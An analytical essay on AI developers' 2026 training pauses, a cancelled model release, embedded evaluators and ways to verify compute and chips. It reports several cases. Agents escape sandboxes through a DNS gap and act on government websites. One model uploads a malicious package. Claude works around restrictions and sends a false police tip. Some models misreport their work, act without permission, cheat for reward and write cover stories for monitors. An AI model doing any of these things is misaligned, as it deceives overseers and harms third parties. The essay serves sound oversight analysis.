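Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice paused training on its most advanced models and cancelled a release, and Anthropic postponed a training run. These decisions are better evidence of whether a developer would stop than any policy is, but some slow development much more than others. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. It can also keep improving its methods while a training run is delayed, which is why Lifland thinks Anthropic's six-week delay set capabilities back by only two or three days. Halting capability research would slow development far more, and OpenAI's pauses have come closest to that so far.

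### Five tests of a promise

A promise to halt is credible to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. Outsiders can see whether the trigger has occurred.
2. Someone other than the chief executive can call the halt.
3. Breaking the promise costs the company something.
4. The company can't rewrite the promise just before it applies.
5. The company has kept the promise when keeping it was expensive.

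The chief executive matters because investors judge that person largely on growth, which a halt would stop. A record of restraint that cost the company money is the hardest of the five to fake, but it is still an imperfect guide, because a company that gave up a month's sales might not give up its place at the frontier.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models on research where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. The company soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the other work piece by piece.

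On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. Its written framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). During the summer OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. By 18 August its largest planned run and a good deal of other work were still on hold, but smaller training runs continued.

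This is probably the best example of a company's written policy holding it back. The policy required the company to hold back unless there was proof that Astra wasn't dangerous. OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

The slowdown was short. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had some reason to think the model behaved better. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based partly on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

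On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of a sealed test environment when it was supposed to be looking up information. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later.

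On 25 September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and its developer service kept running. The company decided never to restart the training run in which the escape occurred, even though that run already penalised the model for such behaviour. It planned to start a new run with more alignment work.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Because the condition depended on OpenAI's own confidence, nobody outside the company could have predicted when the pause would end. It ended four weeks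 later, on 23 October. By then OpenAI had tightened security and barred frontier models from the internet during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI stopped training without waiting for anyone else to stop first, and it released a new flagship model 25 days after resuming. So a company can stop training for a month by itself and stay near the frontier. This is evidence against the view that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible, though we can't infer much from it about a year-long pause.

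### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days into the second pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to continuing without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

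Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that she linked the problem to one of the model's strengths, its increased persistence, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

Neither fault was among the triggers in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which are all dangerous abilities, such as hacking. OpenAI withheld the model because of how it behaved. The decision is an encouraging sign that the company is willing to act, but a reader of the framework could not have predicted it.

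OpenAI gave up one release and moved on to future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Its customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and it had launched two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI was also short of chips, and a company that can't serve everyone who wants its current model loses less by holding back the next one. Earlier in September, heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

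OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers got a better model between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test of professional work, on which the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. The delay therefore seems to have done OpenAI little commercial harm, although the bad publicity about a deceptive model may have hurt it too.

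OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for hacking, and "high" for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In August the possibility of a "critical" rating had been enough to slow development. By November OpenAI was selling a model with that rating, not a weaker one, having decided that its safeguards were now sufficient. A conditional pause is supposed to work this way, but only if the safeguards really are sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide that, with oversight from the board.

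### Anthropic cuts off the internet

Anthropic's suspension in October was much narrower. On 9 October, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

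Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension didn't cover training, ordinary internal use or sales, and the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 within a month. The main drawback was probably that the evaluations became less informative. An agent without internet access can't do any harm online, but its testers also learn less about what it would do with access.

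Anthropic had made a more expensive change over the summer. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which models had got out, because of errors in how an outside partner had set up the test network. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and pausing non-essential training, 北京商报 reported. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that rate the engineers' pay comes to

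$$150 \times \$400{,}000 = \$60 \text{ million a year},$$

and the products they would have worked on are presumably worth more. The pause in training is harder to assess, because Anthropic decides which training is essential.

### The employees' warning

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept building models that some of their own staff consider too dangerous to release. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and in internal tests they were difficult or impossible to contain or control.

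The sources blamed reinforcement learning for part of the problem, since more capable models find better ways to cheat for a reward. They also said that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, monitoring a model's reasoning, one of the main ways to catch a dangerous model, is failing as models become more dangerous.

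Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third option was to stop releasing frontier models but keep using them internally, perhaps selling products based on them to businesses and scientists. That would still bring in money, but the riskiest work would continue, since both escapes by OpenAI's agents happened inside the company.

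OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the central point better, writing, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It also said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned its delayed training run. Neither company announced a new halt in its reply, so the warning had not yet led anyone to stop work or make a sacrifice.

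The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't tell what share of the staff agrees with them. But employees have inside knowledge and, in many cases, presumably a financial interest in their company's success, so their alarm deserves more weight than a competitor's similar warning. Some of the sources also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If they are right, the companies would fail the test about who can call a halt when it mattered.

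### How the record scores

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the trigger | Partly: it announced Astra's possible "critical" rating, but it does the rating itself | Rarely: its duty to delay depends on what it believes about rivals |
| Someone other than the chief executive can call a halt | Staff can pause a single activity; leaders decide about models | One employee shares the final decision; the board usually hears afterwards |
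| Breaking the promise is costly | No clear case yet | Apparently not very |
| The company can't rewrite it at the last moment | Fails | Fails |
| The company kept it when that was expensive | Two pauses and a cancelled release, at an undisclosed cost | A delayed run and 150 reassigned engineers, but it dropped its 2023 promise |

OpenAI does best on one part of the second test. Under the procedure it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, whereas under Anthropic's appendix on competitors it usually means no delay. But OpenAI's procedure applies to only one activity at a time. After the escape on 20 September, staff had the alert in under 20 minutes, but OpenAI took another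 five days to pause all training.

Dropping its commitment to pause seems to have cost Anthropic little money. By early June, little more than three months later, it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

Both companies can rewrite their policies whenever they like. When OpenAI described the pause in the August document, it also announced that it would revise its framework. It intended to make the framework stricter, but nothing would have prevented the company from loosening it.

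The record therefore contains one clear refusal to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and several delays to training, but no open-ended halt to capability research. OpenAI's September pause came closest. It covered training, evaluation and tool use for the latest models, but it lasted four weeks, and researchers could presumably still plan the next run. In every case the companies were responding to faults they thought they could fix, and no developer has yet had to decide what to do about a fault it couldn't fix.

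### "We would stop"

Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and has promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

It is hard to say what evidence would change his mind. If one model turns out to be dangerous, that shows only that Anthropic built that model badly, and the same is true of the next one. Someone can always believe that a better method will work. The promise also sets a very high bar for stopping. Read literally, it would let Anthropic continue even after concluding that it did not know how to make its next model safe, as long as it believed that somebody would find out eventually.

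A more useful promise would specify which failures would make the developer stop. For example, Anthropic could commit to stop if two successive generations of models deceived their monitors despite its best attempts at a fix, or if it could not contain a model after six months of trying. The people who spoke to Mills described early signs of both problems. Some employees, but not all, have already concluded that the problem isn't fixable, so it matters a great deal who "we" refers to in Amodei's sentence. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other employee make the final judgement on risk.

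Outside evaluators could judge the evidence instead. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, but their access doesn't let them stop anything. The company could agree in advance to stop if both the evaluators and a majority of its own alignment researchers answered no to a fixed question, such as whether they expect the next model to be controllable. This would still rely on judgement, but the people judging would have less to lose from stopping.

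### Who benefits from slowing down

People suspected companies of calling for a slowdown out of self-interest before the September essays. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fudan University described this as a call for other laboratories to slow down or pause, which is rather stronger than the quotation, and noted that it came only days after the reported share filing. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing a week later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of locking in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

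Sacks's version of the charge is regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford tests and auditors more easily than small ones, so even a sensible rule may protect the leading companies. His dare in September was a fair test of whether the companies were sincere. OpenAI paused training 13 days later, and Anthropic postponed its next big run. Sacks could reply that both were making security repairs they had to make anyway. He was not persuaded, and called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture too, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

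Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, but argues that good intentions give way to commercial ones. He argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. For instance, Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects the company to revise the plan if it gets in the way. He also expects the embedded evaluators to fail. If they earn far less than the staff around them, they will end up applying for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will come from people invested in its success. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and says that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose large fines.

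The November essay answers part of this. Amodei now wants legislation, including government power to block risky training. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he also says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that AI companies that comply with the law should still be open to lawsuits for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Karpf's point about fines still applies to Anthropic's voluntary arrangements in the meantime.

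Amodei also points to his company's record, writing that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz considers this partly true. In his view, Anthropic sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

A self-interested call can be correct. The motive matters most when people have to take a company's word for something, such as whether it would stop on its own.

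### Telling sincerity from self-interest

Restraint is strong evidence of sincerity only when an insincere company would be unlikely to show it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's call to slow down is sincere, and the company then cancels a release it can easily do without. A sincere company might do this 90% of the time, and a self-serving one 60% of the time, because the publicity is good. The odds of sincerity become 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, which raises the probability to only 60%. If the company instead gives up a year's growth, which a sincere company might do 50% of the time and a self-serving one 5% of the time, the odds become 10 to 1, and the probability rises to about 91%.

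The restraint of 2026 mostly resembles the cheaper example. A sincere company would do several things that a self-serving one would avoid. It would slow its internal research as well as its releases, and support rules that bind the leader more tightly than the companies behind it. It would publish evidence that made its own models look bad before anyone forced it to. It would also still want a slowdown when it was about to overtake a rival, and not only when it was ahead or short of chips. (Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, around the time that OpenAI was turning away new Pro subscribers.)

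Decisions about going public offer one real comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, citing as evidence that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic has since gone public. According to Berkowitz, Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf still trusts Altman less than Amodei, and Altman may have had other reasons for waiting. A public company can still hold back a model, but shareholders will make that harder.

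Anthropic's next opportunity to show that it would stop comes in January, when its postponed training run is due to begin. If the security and alignment work isn't finished by then, a second delay would be better evidence than the first because it would hurt the company more.

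## Ways to check what rivals are doing

Anthropic's promises to delay mostly depend on strong evidence about its competitors, which hardly anyone can supply. Benchmarks, announcements and leaks still leave people guessing about a lot. People with a right to inspect a company or a data centre could replace some of those guesses with facts, and a few of them got the chance to do so in 2026.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

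Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company itself, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument seems right. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses that tests of a finished model would have missed.

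Within a week of its September commitment, Anthropic had a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get access much like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

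The terms for publishing improved too. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The company can still redact confidential information, but METR may tell readers that it has done so and whether the findings depend on what is missing. This is how the public knows that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment of the company's speed.

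For that assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

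Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. METR's lack of authority matters less if evaluators only need to establish facts, but its lack of independence matters just as much.

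Bank supervisors also have the advantage of examining many banks, so they can compare them without passing one bank's secrets to another. METR has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. Apart from exceptions METR noted, the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more in November, when the subject was how fast it was moving. Two reports are limited evidence, but companies may be more willing to show rivals how careful they are than how fast they are moving.

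Embedded evaluators can mislead people in both directions. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below twofold, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR read the private version and later suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more. But the correction came in November, so a rival deciding what to do in September would have had only the milder version. People may assume that a company with embedded evaluators has nothing worse to report than it has published.

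The same assessment could also cause a false alarm. Using Anthropic's own capability index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4 times. The estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. A competitor who saw only the 1.9 figure might speed up in response to a measurement error.

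A company's secrets include how much compute it has and how it trains its models. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. An evaluator that works at several companies needs such restrictions because anyone who broke into its files could learn several companies' secrets.

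### Accounts of where the chips go

An audited account of compute would provide figures that people could compare across companies, whereas evaluators mostly provide judgements. Larsen and Dean propose a three-step process called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. First, the company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as the user, the model and the data. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses. Finally, the company publishes the share of compute that went to each use, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

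Chips differ in power, so the company has to convert their hours into a common unit, such as the work of one H100. This matters a good deal. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 50,000 newer chips, each three times as powerful, for capability research. By number of chips, research takes a third of its compute. By the work they can do, it takes

$$\frac{3 \times 50{,}000}{100{,}000 + 3 \times 50{,}000} = 60\%.$$

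An auditor who checked a random sample of jobs would almost certainly miss a huge training run, which might be one job among millions. It would be better to weight the sample by chip-hours, so that the largest jobs are the most likely to be checked.

Many disputes would be about work with two purposes. Training a model to be more honest makes it safer and also more useful as a research assistant. A cheaper way of running models lets a company serve more customers and generate more training data. Tests of a new model can reveal dangers and also help researchers learn which of their training methods worked. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, anything that improves capability counts, so a company that does a lot of safety research with useful side effects could appear to be racing.

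Rivals need to know a company's total compute as well as the share it uses for capability research, because a low share can be falsely reassuring. A company that uses 20% of the equivalent of a million H100s for capability research is doing more of it than one that uses 50% of the equivalent of 300,000. Rivals could also be alarmed by a single high quarter. If a company uses 50% of its compute for research in the quarter of a big training run and 10% in each of the other three, its average for the year is only 20%.

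The published shares would reveal some information even without the logs. Anyone who could estimate a company's total compute from its data centres could work out its research budget, and a sudden rise might show that a new model was coming. Annual averages would hide the timing but make the account less useful as a warning. The auditor would see far more than the public, including which data and methods the company was trying. Larsen and Dean published the scheme quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

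### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for any AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

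Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

| Layer | Who does it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Its models' abilities and alignment, during training and deployment |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Whether the first layer works and staff fix the problems it finds |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls work |
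| 4 | An independent committee of the board | The reports from all the others, and whether the company acts on them |

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The text refers vaguely to possible future laws.

As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers gives one company any information about another. The outside auditor's report goes to the audited company's board. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that could be the most useful part. If they adopted the same audit questions and let the auditors publish the answers, each company could compare its rivals' controls with its own. No Chinese developer signed, so the comparison would still leave out some of the rivals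 that American companies worry about most.

An outside audit of this kind could easily make a company look safer than it is, because the auditor checks whether controls work as intended, and even a weak control can do that. Careful companies could also look worse than careless ones. Anthropic learned of its models' three escapes by reviewing old test runs, and a company that hadn't looked would have had none to report. The accord as it stands exposes few secrets to rivals, though auditors and board members would learn of weaknesses that the company hadn't yet fixed.

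### Counting another country's chips

Governments can check a foreign state by looking for its AI chips, though they can't rely on a company's auditors to do this. The chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, proposes finding existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies, and tracking new ones from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored sites, and would try to tell whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.

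*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes checks inside a declared data centre. Inspectors can count the chips and match each one to a unique identifier, look for signs of tampering, and compare the site's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Tamper-evident cameras could reveal whether anyone moved chips. Inspectors could also visit during construction and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

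Electricity makes a good cross-check but a poor test by itself. Suppose inspectors can predict the power use of a site with 100,000 H100s to within 5%. They then couldn't distinguish it from a site with 105,000. The extra 5,000 chips, at full speed, could reach the treaty's training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{5{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over two days. The same 5% could make an honest site appear to be hiding 5,000 chips, perhaps because its cooling worked harder in a hot summer. Inspectors would have to go in and count.

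The more serious false reassurance comes from a perfect count of declared chips, because it leaves out any undeclared ones. Suppliers can help detect undeclared sites, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. A country that orders cooling and power equipment for a site it hasn't declared would need to explain the order.

Inspections also reveal where a country's chips are, which is useful to anyone planning to sabotage them. Checking what the chips are doing can expose training methods and, if security is poor, the models themselves. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and enforce such agreements, assesses only technical feasibility. It sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well be harder to solve than the engineering ones.

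### The US–China hotline

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to much less. Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Both sides did announce a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details.

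On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents. The talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, Abiri's column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the talks as due that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

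A hotline carries only what each government decides to report, so it can't verify anything. Silence could mean that nothing has happened, nobody noticed, or officials decided to keep quiet. A warning could also cause alarm. If China reported that an experimental agent had escaped and might be attacking American networks, officials in Washington would have to decide whether it was an accident or a cover story. The call would also reveal that China had a model capable of the attack, and the risk of revealing such capabilities gives each side a reason to delay calling. An agreed list of incidents that must be reported, with deadlines, would give governments less discretion over what to report and when.

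### A certificate for Anthropic

Anthropic's appendix on competitors requires it to match its rivals' safety if there is strong evidence that every one with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk. An auditor would have to establish at least six facts for this scenario:

| Fact | Best source | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which known competitors have such a model or soon will | Embedded evaluators, with compute accounts as a cross-check | "Soon" requires a forecast |
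| That nobody is missing from the list | Chip records, inspections and intelligence | A hidden project |
| That each competitor's argument for safety is strong | Embedded evaluators who can test the model and question staff | Experts disagree about what is strong enough |
| That the safeguards cover every copy of the model, including internal ones | Embedded evaluators, with logs of all computing jobs | Chips outside the logs |
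| How each competitor's safety compares with Anthropic's | One evaluator with access to all of them | Some competitors refuse |
| That all this is still true | Continuous access | A report that is months old |

METR could supply parts of this for OpenAI, Google and Meta if they gave it the access it has at Anthropic. It would need new agreements with xAI and with any Chinese developer close enough to matter. A company that publishes its model weights, such as Moonshot, would be an especially difficult case, because it could hardly argue that it had contained the risk from a model that anyone can download and modify. If one such developer were about to reach the threshold, the scenario probably wouldn't apply, however careful everyone else was.

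The chance of an error also grows with the number of competitors certified. If an auditor certifies three, and each certificate independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 27% chance that at least one is wrong. Competitors have a motive to cause such errors, because looking careful could oblige Anthropic to wait. Their own statements about safety therefore shouldn't count for much.

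Without showing Anthropic the evidence, the auditor could tell it only whether the scenario applied and, if so, which of Anthropic's safeguards fell short. This would protect the competitors' methods. It would also be safer than a detailed ranking, since learning that a rival is close can tempt a leader to cut corners. But even a yes would tell Anthropic something valuable about how advanced its competitors were, so their lawyers would want to approve the wording first.

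### What nobody can check yet

The biggest gap in these checks is progress in methods. An idea takes up no space and uses no electricity, and a researcher can carry it to another company. If methods become three times as efficient each year, inspectors who confirm that a rival's compute hasn't changed for two years will miss a ninefold increase in what it can do with that compute. Evaluators inside the company could measure some of this by comparing old and new training runs, but the results are what a developer most wants to hide. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their proposed ban on such research. Interviewers can ask what people are working on, but may not recognise an important idea when they hear it.

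Small hidden projects are the other gap. One of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored would need about two years to reach the training ceiling, but a hundred of them working together would need about a week. Slow connections between the sites might make them a tenth as efficient, which would lengthen that to about ten weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and doesn't settle whether someone could break an agreement with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

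*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could still expose a project split between small sites. But whistleblowers are much more likely to expose big projects. If each staff member had a 1% chance per year of reporting a secret project, one with 500 staff would almost certainly be discovered within a year, while one with 20 staff would have only an 18% chance of discovery. Even 1% is probably far too high for a closed state. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, was enormous, yet it operated for more than a decade before Pasechnik defected to the West.
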